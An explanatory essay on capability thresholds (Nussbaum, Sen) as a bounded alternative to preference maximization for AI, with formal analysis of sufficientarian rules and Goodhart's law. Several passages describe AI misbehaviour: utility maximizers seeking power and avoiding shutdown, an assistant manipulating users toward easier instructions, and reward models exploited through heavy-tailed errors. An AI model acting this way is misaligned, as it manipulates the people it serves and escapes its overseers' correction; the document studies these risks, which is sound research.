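# Minimum Capability Thresholds as a Bounded Target for AI

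## Central capabilities, minimum thresholds and preference maximization

The capabilities approach is a way of judging how well people's lives are going, and how just their society is, by what each person is actually able to do and be. The economist Amartya Sen introduced it in a 1979 lecture as an alternative to judging by income or by how satisfied people feel. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of minimum justice on it, with a list of ten central capabilities and a threshold for each, meaning a minimum level that every citizen can claim.

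Sen and Nussbaum write about governments, constitutions and development policy, but an AI system that acts on behalf of many people also needs a standard for doing well by them. The usual standard in AI research is to satisfy people's preferences as much as possible. Nussbaum's theory suggests a different goal, which is to bring everyone up to a minimum threshold in each of ten central capabilities without having to maximize any of them.

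### Capability and functioning

People value being well nourished, staying free of avoidable illness and moving about as they like. Sen (1988), in *The Concept of Development*, calls such "doings" and "beings" functionings. A person's capability is the set of all combinations of functionings the person could choose, though they live only one. Each combination describes a possible life as a list with one entry per functioning (nourished or not, literate or not, and so on).

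The distinction matters most when two people end up in the same state for different reasons. *Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen, 2005) compares Mahatma Gandhi, fasting in protest against British rule in India, with a famine victim. Neither is well nourished, so they are alike in that functioning, but only Gandhi could choose to eat regularly. A survey that recorded only body weight would miss this difference. A survey of incomes would also mislead, because a disabled person can do far less than an able-bodied person with the same money.

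In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) distinguishes internal capabilities from combined capabilities. Internal capabilities are trained abilities and states of the person, such as health, confidence or political skill. Combined capabilities are those abilities plus the outside conditions that let the person use them. A country that teaches its citizens to argue about politics but represses political speech has given them the internal capability without the combined one. Her thresholds concern combined capabilities.

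Nussbaum and Sen both want governments to aim at capability and leave functioning to the individual. If a state had force-fed Gandhi during a fast, it would have improved his nutrition but wronged him. Nussbaum allows a few exceptions. Governments may require children to attend school, because adult capability depends on it, and they must not let citizens trade respectful treatment for money.

### Ten capabilities, with a minimum for each

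Nussbaum's list, in brief:

1. Life: living to the end of a human life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: good health, including reproductive health, with adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: free movement, safety from assault, and choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind, with an adequate education and freedom of expression and worship.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without a development stunted by fear.
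6. Practical reason: forming one's own idea of a good life and planning by it.
7. Affiliation: living with and caring about other people, and having the standing of an equal among them.
8. Other species: living in some relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughter and recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

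The items are abstract on purpose. Nussbaum leaves it to each nation to specify them and to set the exact thresholds, within limits.

This goal is distinctive mostly because of the rules that come with the list. One rule is that the aim is a set of capabilities for each person, so a good total or average is not enough. Nussbaum applies this even within the family, which many governments have treated as a single unit. She also notes that poor residents of the Indian state of Gujarat may take pride in the state's development while gaining little from it, and this pride does not count as a share of the gains.

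She also rules out making up for a lack of one capability with more of another, or with money. Someone whose government has violated their religious freedom has a claim against it, however comfortable and well fed they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* gives the example of a sporting icon who cannot read. That person would get a high overall score, but on a capability account they still lack literacy, and the remedy is to teach them to read.

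Nussbaum offers only a partial theory of justice. She argues that a just society must lift everyone over all ten thresholds, but that this may not be sufficient, and she takes no general position on how to handle inequalities above them. Philosophers call this kind of principle sufficientarian because its concern is that everyone has enough. For political and religious liberties, however, having enough means having the same as everyone else. Giving women half a vote would be an insult even if half a vote were in some sense ample. Schooling may also require something close to equality, while for housing it may be enough that everyone's is decent and ample, even if some houses are better than others.

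Nussbaum refines her account with Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit's concept of security, which means that a person should be able to count on a capability for the future. Her running example is Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat who had left an abusive husband and lived on a loan from her brothers. The loan gave her access to work and health care, but her brothers could demand repayment or turn her out of the house at any time. A later loan from a women's organization gave her much the same options on terms she could rely on. Requiring security is sensible, but it complicates the idea of a minimum threshold, because security comes in degrees and one can nearly always add a little more.

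Together, the rules describe a bounded target, which is a goal that an agent can fully achieve and beyond which more of the same thing does not count as better. With ten capabilities per person, a town of a thousand people has ten thousand possible shortfalls, or gaps between a person's level of a capability and its threshold. The town meets the target when no shortfalls remain. Until then, it may face what Nussbaum calls tragic choices, in which every available course wrongs somebody.

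### Sen's version has no finishing line

Sen adopts neither the list nor the threshold. He is willing to name capabilities that matter, such as being well nourished, being educated and taking part in public life, and he accepts that some basic ones are easy to agree on. But he objects to a single list that theorists fix in advance for all societies. He does not see how anyone could choose the items and their weights without knowing what the list is for, and he thinks the choice should be made through public reasoning. He writes that pure theory cannot "freeze" such a list for all time.

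Sen also does not require a complete ranking. Suppose four people value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. All four still value a unit of health more than a unit of literacy, so they all prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health. Sen thinks such partial agreement is often enough to act on.

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, replies that the result is too vague to serve as an account of justice. Freedoms can conflict, as when a firm's freedom to pollute limits other people's freedom to enjoy clean air. Some are also unjust in themselves, such as a husband's freedom to force sex on his wife, which many legal systems long protected. In a public discussion in 2001, Sen answered that freedom, like male strength, is always good in itself, though people can use it badly. Nussbaum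 was not satisfied, and she seems to be right that someone has to say which freedoms count.

Of the two versions, only Nussbaum's can supply a bounded target for an AI, because it identifies a state in which the job is done. Sen's only lets an observer compare two states of affairs, at least sometimes. But Sen's worry about lists applies to Nussbaum's version, and it would apply even more clearly to a list that a company's engineers wrote into a machine without public discussion.

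Sen points out that women tend to live longer than men when both receive equal care, so an agent concerned only with equalizing the capability to live long would have a reason to give women less medical attention than men for the same illness. He takes this to show that capabilities measure people's opportunities but not the fairness of the process. Nussbaum's minimum levels reduce the problem, since she does not ask for equal lifespans, but a target defined only by outcomes could still permit unfair means of reaching them.

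### Preference maximization and the case against it

Preference maximization means choosing whatever satisfies people's preferences to the greatest total extent. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, break the view behind it into four theses:

- Human behaviour roughly maximizes the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility function (a number for each outcome) can represent.
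- Rational agents maximize expected utility, the probability-weighted average of those numbers, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their preferences in aggregate.

They dispute all four. The theses do describe part of AI practice, or at least part of how practitioners talk about it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would pick, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

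There is a serious argument for adding preferences up. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about it in 1955. Suppose that every person's preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility, that the AI system's do too, and that people share the same beliefs about what is likely. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y*, so does the system. Then its utility function has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

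*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

Here *U*₁ to *U*ₙ are the individual utility functions and the weights *w* are fixed. Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal.

A sum of this kind allows the trades that Nussbaum forbids. With equal weights, taking ten units from one person and giving one unit each to eleven others raises the total, whatever the ten units were. Sen has long objected to such totals in economics. Maximizing total welfare means giving each extra dollar to whoever turns it into the most welfare, so a disabled person who needs costly equipment to reach the same level will tend to get less.

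Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the theorem's assumptions. One is completeness, which requires that for any two outcomes, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. People often violate it. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom may find neither better without thinking them equal, which a utility function cannot represent.

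The traditional argument against such gaps in an agent's preferences is that a clever trader could exploit them, leading the agent through a series of swaps that leaves it worse off than when it started. Citing work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the agent can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. If that is right, rationality does not require a designer to reduce everything to one number, and a target with ten separate parts is at least not irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also worry about safety, because theorists have shown that maximizers of a wide range of utility functions tend to seek power over their environment and to avoid shutdown.

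The objection to preference maximization that bears most directly on Nussbaum's alternative is that people adjust what they want to what they can get. Sen's examples from 1985 include the beggar, the landless labourer, the overworked servant and the "subdued and subjugated housewife", who all come to terms with their situation and may say they are content. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. If we take them at face value, we find little or no deprivation, and so, as Nussbaum points out, we favour whatever arrangement produced them. Strength of preference is no better a guide. A motorcyclist might pay a good deal for the right to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, but Nussbaum holds that, of these two rights, justice requires only the right to vote.

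A powerful AI system could make the problem worse. Hardship shaped the housewife's preferences without anyone planning it, but a system rewarded for satisfying preferences has an incentive to shape them. It can increase its reward by giving people what they want or by getting them to want something easier to provide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a version of this in which an assistant that collects reward across many tasks has an incentive to persuade its user to give it instructions that are easier to satisfy.

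The obvious fix is to aim at informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder. This corrects plain mistakes, but it helps less when oppression or addiction has really changed someone's values, since that person may want the same things even if better informed. Discounting what people say they want is also risky. Critics have called Nussbaum's list paternalistic and suggested that it reflects the values of a typical American liberal. When the development scholar Sabina Alkire evaluated projects in Pakistan with the people they served, she found that even very poor participants valued religion and social participation as well as material gains, which an outside planner might not have guessed.

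Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not argue for capability thresholds. They think preference-based rewards are acceptable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. For broader systems, they want standards that suit the system's social role and are negotiated by the people affected. They also argue that current training is better than its description as preference learning, because raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless and seldom report what they personally want. The closest they come to a threshold is a footnote on how people weigh their values, which suggests that people might keep some values within a set range while maximizing others.

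### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A machine needs something it can measure, so it optimizes a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. The reward model's score is a proxy for good answers. National income per head is an older proxy for how well people live. In Sen's comparison for 1984, South Africa had an income per head of $2,340 and a life expectancy of 54 years, while China had $310 and 69 years.

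Proxies are still often useful, because in ordinary conditions the measure and the real goal tend to rise together. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the real goal once someone optimizes it hard. The early gains are mostly genuine, but as the search continues, the optimizer runs out of real improvements and starts to find options that score well for reasons unrelated to the goal. A stronger optimizer searches further and finds more of these options. There are formal results on when this happens and how bad it gets.

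A bounded target looks promising here. If the damage comes from pushing a measure ever higher, a system that stops at "enough" may stop while raising the measure still serves the goal. A preference maximizer has no such stopping point, because it can almost always satisfy someone a little more.

However, thresholds need proxies as much as preferences do, and capabilities are especially hard to observe. Nussbaum infers that Gujarat's citizens have political capabilities from the fact that many of them take part in politics, and concedes that it is hard to do otherwise. Her thresholds are also high. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no country yet meets them all, though she has suggested that Finland may be close. A system with this goal would therefore have a lot of optimizing to do before it could stop. The question is whether a goal that a system can fully achieve holds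 up better under strong optimization than one it can never finish.

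## Writing capability thresholds as a target an AI system could follow

Capabilities already appear briefly in the literature on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) considers six things a system could align with: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if informed and rational, their objective interests, and moral values. Aligning with objective interests would mean doing what is best for the person, whatever they wanted. In discussing this option, Gabriel cites Sen and Nussbaum and notes that capability measures have won some acceptance across cultures.

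He thinks the main advantages of such a system are that it would not help people harm themselves and would be less likely to harm others on a user's behalf. He also thinks people disagree less about what makes a life go well than about which goals are rational. More recently, *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls for AI systems that understand and enhance human flourishing, to complement work on preventing harm.

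But Gabriel finds the option incomplete. Stealing may be in someone's interest, but that doesn't entitle them to steal. Punishing an innocent person would be wrong even if it averted violence. An interest-based system also needs a way to settle conflicts between people and to decide whether future people and animals count. Gabriel favours principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair.

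Elsewhere, he observes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as possible, fits most easily with moral theories that also call for maximizing something. He mentions theories on which people need only have enough of certain goods, and suggests that aiming for enough might partly solve the safety problems of strong optimization. He doesn't work out how to apply this aim to capabilities. Doing so requires several choices that the phrase "meet the thresholds" leaves unspecified.

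### A person's options as a set

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) turns the capabilities approach into a formal model of how an AI system affects one person. One of its examples is an older adult who wants to read.

Her resources, *x*, include money, housing, information, the books she can get hold of, and an AI reading aid if she can buy one. She can exchange some resources for others, so the model covers every combination she could obtain. Her characteristics, *c*, determine what she can do with these resources. For example, she needs working eyesight and must have learned to read English. London and Heidari add a list of social conditions, *s*, which Sen's notation lacked. These include whether there is a library near her, whether a bus goes there, and whether local norms allow her to use the library.

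A pattern of use, *f*, is one way of putting all this to work, such as a weekly trip to the library. The result is a list of functionings, *b*:

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

At the moment of choice, she can pick her resources and her pattern of use, but not her eyesight or the bus routes. *Q* is the set of every *b* she could reach. Sen calls this set her capability, and London and Heidari call it her freedom.

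Next come the thresholds. A vector *θ* gives the minimum acceptable level for each central capability, so with Nussbaum's list it has ten entries. A function *r* scores each possible life *b* on the same ten capabilities. The lives that reach the minimum on all of them form a smaller set:

*Q*∗ = all *b* in *Q* for which *r*(*b*) ≥ *θ* in every entry

London and Heidari hold that every person has a right to a non-empty *Q*∗. During his fast, Gandhi still had a well-nourished life in his *Q*∗, but the famine victim did not. To be in *Q*∗, a life has to reach all the thresholds at once. Someone who can keep her job only by ruining her health, and keep her health only by quitting, may have an empty *Q*∗ even though she could reach either threshold separately.

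The entries of *θ* can vary from person to person, but only with *c*, not with wealth or nationality. London and Heidari allow this variation because a profound disability may prevent someone from reaching the usual level of some capability.

### Two conditions for a permissible interaction

London and Heidari use "interaction" to mean anything a person or an AI system does that changes someone else's resources, characteristics or social conditions. They give two conditions an interaction must meet to be morally permissible.

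The first is that it must not empty *Q*∗. If the person could live above every threshold before the system acted, at least one such life must remain open to them afterwards. This requirement is deliberately weak. A system could reduce the person's options from a thousand acceptable lives to one without violating it. London and Heidari reply that the threshold is a social minimum and doesn't measure how well someone's life is going by their own standards. People may also reasonably give up some options in return for something else.

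The second condition protects the person's best available lives. A function *v* gives each life a separate score on each of the person's own considered goals, such as career and family. One life beats another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The best available lives are those in *Q* that no other life beats. After a permissible interaction, each of these lives must either remain open or have a replacement that is at least as good on every goal.

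Suppose a man who worries about his elderly mother's safety installs a monitoring device in her home. She may still be above all ten thresholds. But if she cares more about privacy than safety, the device may have left her unable to live the lives she valued most, and the interaction fails the second condition. London and Heidari use a case like this to illustrate unjustified paternalism.

The second condition is much harder to accept once an AI system affects many people. Read literally, it forbids a tax that lifts a poor family over a threshold if the tax makes a rich person's best available life even slightly worse. Helping one job applicant could also violate it if another applicant loses out on the job as a result. London and Heidari acknowledge that their model has no rule for ranking different people's claims, which they regard as a matter of justice outside the model. So their second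 condition is a plausible standard for a personal assistant, but probably not for a system that allocates resources across a population.

They also warn against putting the model in computer-readable form to automate compliance, though they recognize that its notation might tempt engineers to do so. They expect serious ethical and technical problems if anyone tries. They intend the model instead to give AI developers and ethicists a shared vocabulary.

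A machine would need data on each person's characteristics and social conditions, which developers often leave out. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) discusses a widely used American algorithm that predicted patients' health risks from their past health spending. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Spending tracks need only among people who can get care. In London and Heidari's terms, the developers had assumed the same *s* for everyone. A system that estimated *Q*∗ from similar data could wrongly report that a threshold had been met because its data did not show who was excluded.

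### Four instructions that sound alike

Even with perfect data, the thresholds alone don't specify what an AI system should do. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose giving AI the task of ensuring that everyone has enough without exceeding the planet's environmental limits. They define the aim as meeting several thresholds at once, without letting one substitute for another or pushing any single objective to an extreme. They think a system with this task is less likely to become a runaway maximizer than one told to maximize GDP.

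Their definition rules out covering a lack of health care with extra income. It doesn't say what to do when some thresholds are out of reach, and O'Neill and colleagues themselves note that billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. There are at least four instructions a designer might have in mind:

- The floor rule: never push anyone below a threshold.
- The headcount rule: maximize the number of people who are at or above every threshold.
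- The shortfall rule: minimize the total distance by which people fall below the thresholds.
- The probability rule: maximize the probability that everyone is at or above every threshold.

The floor rule is close to London and Heidari's first condition, applied to everyone. It limits what a system may do but sets no goal, so a system that does nothing complies with it. It also barely covers people who are already below the floor. For them, London and Heidari add only a minimal duty not to worsen their access to basic capabilities.

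For this reason a designer would usually combine the floor rule with another goal. Ratti and Graves imagine a company that uses AI to choose which diabetes patients should receive customized meals. The designers have to weigh the benefits against the costs and against cheaper options, such as giving out nutritional advice. Ratti and Graves suggest that a threshold, such as one nutritious meal a day for everyone, could constrain this problem and make it more tractable. That seems right, but the target wouldn't be bounded, because the system would still be maximizing something within the constraint. Gabriel also cautions that engineers must specify such constraints fully in advance, and that trained systems tend to respect them only approximately.

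Under the headcount and shortfall rules, by contrast, the system has work to do and can in principle finish it, because a headcount can't exceed the population and a shortfall can't go below zero. Until it reaches that limit, though, it is still a maximizer.

The rules also differ on Gabriel's scapegoat case, in which a mob will kill several people unless the authorities punish one innocent person. The floor rule forbids a system to arrange the punishment, since the system would be pushing that person below a threshold, while the mob would be responsible for the other deaths. The headcount rule requires the punishment, because more people end up above the threshold. So does the shortfall rule, on any natural measure of the losses. Nussbaum insists that each person has a claim of their own, and a designer who takes that seriously would want at least the floor rule alongside any of the others.

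### Ana and Ben

A small example makes the differences exact. Ana and Ben each have two capabilities, say health and education, measured on a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold of 5 for both. The pair (6, 5) means a health level of 6 and an education level of 5. Shortfall counts only distance below a threshold, and nothing above a threshold offsets it:

total shortfall = the sum of max(0, 5 − level) over both people and both capabilities

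| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Sum of levels | People at or above both thresholds | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 6) | (5, 5) | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (10, 10) | (4, 5) | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (5, 5) | (1, 5) | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | (4, 5) | (4, 5) | 18 | 0 | 2 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of the levels picks outcome 2, because Ana's large gains outweigh Ben's loss of one unit of health. An agent following the headcount, shortfall or probability rule picks outcome 1, where both people have enough. An agent following the floor rule also picks outcome 1 if Ben starts at (5, 5), because moving to outcome 2 would push him below the threshold. This is the case that makes thresholds attractive, and it hardly matters here which of these rules the designer meant.

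The rules give different answers when only outcomes 3 and 4 are available. The headcount rule favours outcome 3, in which one person has enough. The shortfall rule favours outcome 4, because its total gap is 2, compared with 4 in outcome 3. An agent following the probability rule is indifferent, because the probability that everyone has enough is zero either way. Under the floor rule, the answer depends on where Ana and Ben start. If they start in outcome 3, the system should stay there, because moving to outcome 4 would push Ana below a threshold. If they start in outcome 4, it should stay there too, because moving to outcome 3 would make Ben's health much worse when it was already too low, which London and Heidari's extra duty forbids.

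The headcount rule may look crude, but it follows from principles that sound quite humane. Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, prove that a complete and consistent ranking of distributions must be a headcount if it satisfies three conditions:

- Symmetry: swapping two people's shares makes no difference.
- Separability: whether a change to some people's shares is an improvement doesn't depend on what the others have.
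- Sufficientarian judgment: if everyone starts with the same share, and a change to Alice's share makes society worse, then no change to Bob's share can make up for any of the loss.

The last condition is meant to give absolute priority to whoever has fallen behind. Suppose the ranking recognized three grades of share: good, middling and bad. Everyone starts at middling, and then Alice drops to bad, which makes society worse. By sufficientarian judgment, raising Bob from middling to good can't now improve society. But raising him was an improvement before Alice's fall, and by separability it must still be one. This contradiction means the ranking can have at most two grades, enough and not enough, so it can only count how many people have enough.

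The headcount rule gives the system no reason to help someone who can't reach the line. If Ben's health rises from 1 to 4 but is still below the line, the count stays the same. Several philosophers, including some who defend sufficiency, reject headcounts as a guide to policy.

Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, develop alternatives that account for the size of the gaps. One ranks distributions by the total gap, or equivalently the average. Another compares the largest individual gaps first and uses the next largest only to break ties. Both put outcome 4 above outcome 3, but they can rank other distributions differently. If Ana is at (2, 5) and Ben at (5, 5), the total gap and the largest gap are both 3. If both people are at (3, 5), the total is 4 and the largest is 2. The total-gap rule therefore favours the first distribution, while the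 largest-gap rule favours the second.

Adding up shortfalls also allows some of the trade-offs that Nussbaum rules out. Suppose Ben is at (3, 3) and the system can move him to (5, 2). His total shortfall falls from 4 to 3, so under the shortfall rule the system would make the move, even though it cuts his education further below the minimum to improve his health. Thresholds stop Ana's surplus from making up for Ben's deficit, but a reduction in one deficit can still make up for an increase in another. A designer could block this by tracking each capability separately, but then the rule would often fail to rank the options.

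A society must also choose whether one threshold vector or several define enough for a person. Basili and colleagues allow several. A society could decide, for example, that a person has enough at (5, 5), (7, 4) or (4, 7), so that very good health would compensate for slightly too little education. Nussbaum's ban on such compensation requires a single vector. Chambers and Ye capture the ban with a separate condition: if a person's loss of food makes things worse for society, giving that person more clean water can't make up for the loss.

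### When outcomes are uncertain

The probability rule is meant for real systems, which never know for sure what their actions will bring about. Suppose one plan gives a 99% chance that Ana and Ben both end up with enough, and another gives 99.9% at ten times the cost. An agent following the probability rule picks the expensive plan, because spending matters to it only if it makes some shortfall more likely. It gives no weight to what people lose when the money comes from concert halls, basic research or anything else they enjoy above the thresholds. The other rules have a related problem when a designer restates them as expected values, and this pursuit of ever greater certainty is a serious difficulty for any agent that aims for enough.

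The rule becomes more demanding in larger populations. If each of the ten thousand capability levels in a town of a thousand people independently has a 99.99% chance of being at or above its threshold, the chance that all of them are is only about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, each level could have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of being below its threshold.

The rule has the opposite defect when success is impossible. If one resident will certainly die young from an illness, the probability that everyone meets the threshold for life is zero whatever the system does, so the system has no reason to help the other 999. London and Heidari's adjustable thresholds might avoid this in some cases, but only if somebody lowers the threshold for the dying person.

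Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex-post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, point out that earlier work had not examined sufficiency under risk. They propose an "ex-post" approach, which broadly means evaluating each possible outcome and then taking the probabilities into account.

How one evaluates the outcomes still matters. Suppose that under one plan there is a 1% chance that Ben ends up at (1, 5), and under another a 2% chance that he ends up at (4, 5). In every other case both people have enough. The probability rule favours the first plan, which gives a 99% chance that both have enough, compared with 98% under the second. But the expected shortfall is 0.04 under the first plan and 0.02 under the second, so an agent that minimizes expected shortfall would choose the second. Most people would probably agree, since the second plan never leaves Ben in very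 poor health.

### What the numbers leave out

Nussbaum would object to the scale in these examples because it allows health and education to be added together, and her central claim about the ten capabilities is that they differ in kind. London and Heidari share some of this concern. They object to utility functions that put every aspect of a life on one scale, partly because some Kantian philosophers hold that certain interests can't be traded for anything else. Their model therefore keeps the capabilities in separate entries and never sums them.

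The numbered levels also look more precise than they are. A health level of 4 is worse than 5, but the step from 4 to 5 may matter more or less than the step from 1 to 2, or than a step in education. Basili and colleagues build their model from a finite set of ordered levels that observers can verify. They concede that finiteness is a strong assumption, but defend it as suited to practical use.

Political equality also fits the format badly. The yes-or-no grading rules that Basili and colleagues study depend only on each person's own capabilities, but Nussbaum's standard for voting also depends on what other people have. A designer could make "the same vote as everyone else" one of the levels, although the system would then need information about everyone else to tell which level a person had reached.

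The headcount and probability rules require only a yes or no on whether each person reaches the line, and the floor rule requires little more. The shortfall rule requires a scale that measures how far below the line each person is, with distances that are comparable across capabilities and people. This is awkward for the designer, because the shortfall rule is also the only one that gives a system a positive reason to help someone who will remain below the line.

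## What mathematics says about stopping before the maximum

Ana's and Ben's levels were known exactly. A real system would have to work from measurements such as test scores and clinic records, and it would choose the plan whose measurements look best. Whether it does less damage by stopping at "enough" depends on what kinds of errors those measurements contain.

### The proxy as goal plus error

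El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy *M* as the true goal *G* plus an error *ξ*:

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

Suppose there are many plans for improving a town's health. *G* is how much good a plan would really do, and *M* is how much good the measurements suggest it would do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang represent optimization by discarding every plan whose *M* is below a cutoff *m* and taking the average *G* of the rest. A higher cutoff represents stronger optimization.

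This set-up suits capability thresholds because a threshold on a measured capability has the same form, "*M* is at least *m*". If an agent picks at random among the plans that meet the threshold, the expected value of the goal is its average over those plans.

A plan can pass a high cutoff because it is good or because it has a large error in its favour. Which is more likely depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

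Suppose the goal runs from 0 for a useless plan to 1 for a perfect one. To pass a cutoff of *m*, the perfect plan needs an error of at least *m* − 1, and the useless plan needs an error of at least *m*. If errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, the perfect plan is about 7 times as likely as the useless one to pass a cutoff of 2, and about 110 times as likely to pass a cutoff of 5. Here, a higher score is stronger evidence of a good plan.

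Very large errors are rare under a power law, but far more common than under the bell curve. If the chance of an error above *x* is proportional to *x*^−2.5, the perfect plan is 5.7 times as likely as a useless one to pass a cutoff of 2, but only 1.7 times as likely to pass a cutoff of 5 and 1.14 times as likely to pass a cutoff of 20. At a cutoff of 20, almost every plan that passes does so because of a huge error, and a useless plan is nearly as likely as a perfect one to have an error large enough to pass.

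The table shows this for a pool of plans with goal values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The power-law errors have the same exponent as before and a minimum size of 0.1. This gives the proxy a correlation of 0.89 with the goal, which most people would call a good measure. The last column uses normal errors with the same mean and variance.

| Cutoff *m* | Share of plans that pass (power-law errors) | Average goal (power-law errors) | Average goal (normal errors) |
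|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 1.05 | 11% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.007% | 0.55 | 0.99 |

With power-law errors, the average goal value peaks at a cutoff near 1.06, then falls towards 0.5, the average for a plan picked at random from the whole pool. With normal errors, it keeps rising towards 1 as the cutoff increases, but only about one plan in several billion would score as high as 2.

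El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove general versions of both results. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, but very slowly, and the expected value of the goal keeps rising with the proxy. When the goal is bounded and the errors follow a power law, the correlation among the top scorers turns negative, and the expected value of the goal ends up where it would have been without any optimization. In the intermediate case of exponential errors, the expected value of the goal rises and then levels off, so further optimization neither helps nor harms.

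As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that someone using a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 should narrow the options no further than the top 49%. That looks too cautious for the example in the table, where the average goal value keeps improving until only about a tenth of the plans are left.

The tail of the goal matters too. If it is heavier than the tail of the error, extreme scores mostly come from extremely good plans, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the proxy then stays reliable however hard one optimizes it. A bounded target can't rely on this result. Nothing can be better than everyone having enough, so the goal has no upper tail, while the errors in measuring it may still have one. Any score above what full success would produce must therefore be due to error, whereas for someone maximizing people's preferences, a very high score could reflect a very large benefit,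 such as a cure for a common disease.

### Errors that are worst where people are worst off

All of these results except the worst-case one assume that the error is independent of the goal. That assumption is unlikely to hold for capabilities. A measure may be most misleading about the people who get the least care, as with the algorithm that judged patients' health by their past spending.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and distinguish four outcomes of optimizing a proxy ever harder:

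- No Goodhart effect: the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum.
- Benign: the proxy becomes less and less informative, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
- Weak: the goal stays below its maximum.
- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

By these definitions, the power-law example in the table is weak, because the average goal falls only to 0.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more loosely, for any case where the correlation turns negative.

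Majka and El-Mhamdi find that normally distributed errors remain benign even when they depend on the goal, provided the goal varies more than the error does. This condition ensures that the proxy tends to rise with the goal.

The outcome is much worse in their heavy-tailed example, where plans with a low goal value tend to have larger errors. Selecting for a high score therefore also selects for bad plans, and the expected goal value falls to zero, the lowest possible. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Each time the cutoff doubles, the expected goal value falls by a factor of 4 if the error's tail parameter is 3, but by a factor of 16 if the tail is lighter, with a parameter of 5. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing which plans have the large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is.

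El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worst case in which the proxy's errors average zero and have the same small variance at every value of the goal, but have the heaviest tails where the goal is lowest. As the optimizer pushes the proxy up, the goal's expected value falls without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually shape its user's tastes. They scored 100,000 versions of the algorithm with a proxy that underestimated how habit-forming the suggestions were. The proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, yet the version with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. This toy model shows that a feedback loop can produce the kind of error they worry about, though they don't regard it as strong evidence about real systems.

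In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa measured the tails of several chatbot reward models, which are proxies that AI developers use, and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. Kwa also proved that if the errors were heavy-tailed, some ways of behaving would earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original model, even with the standard penalty for straying from that model. The measurements are reassuring about those reward models, but we can infer little from them about a measure of political freedom or bodily integrity.

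### A rule for when to stop

In reinforcement learning, designers can sometimes stop training a system on a proxy reward before further training lowers the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a system's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. Treating these frequencies as coordinates makes each behaviour a point, and all the behaviours open to the system form a solid with flat faces. The system's expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so it rises fastest in one fixed direction. The proxy reward and the true reward each have such a direction, with some angle between them.

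Training moves the point in the proxy's direction. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the true reward also rises at first. Then the point reaches a face of the solid, which marks a limit on what the system can do. From there, training can raise the proxy further only by moving the point along the face, which may lower the true reward. A health service, for example, might first improve its recorded results by treating more patients. Once all its staff are busy, it can improve them further only by taking staff away from patients whose recovery nobody records.

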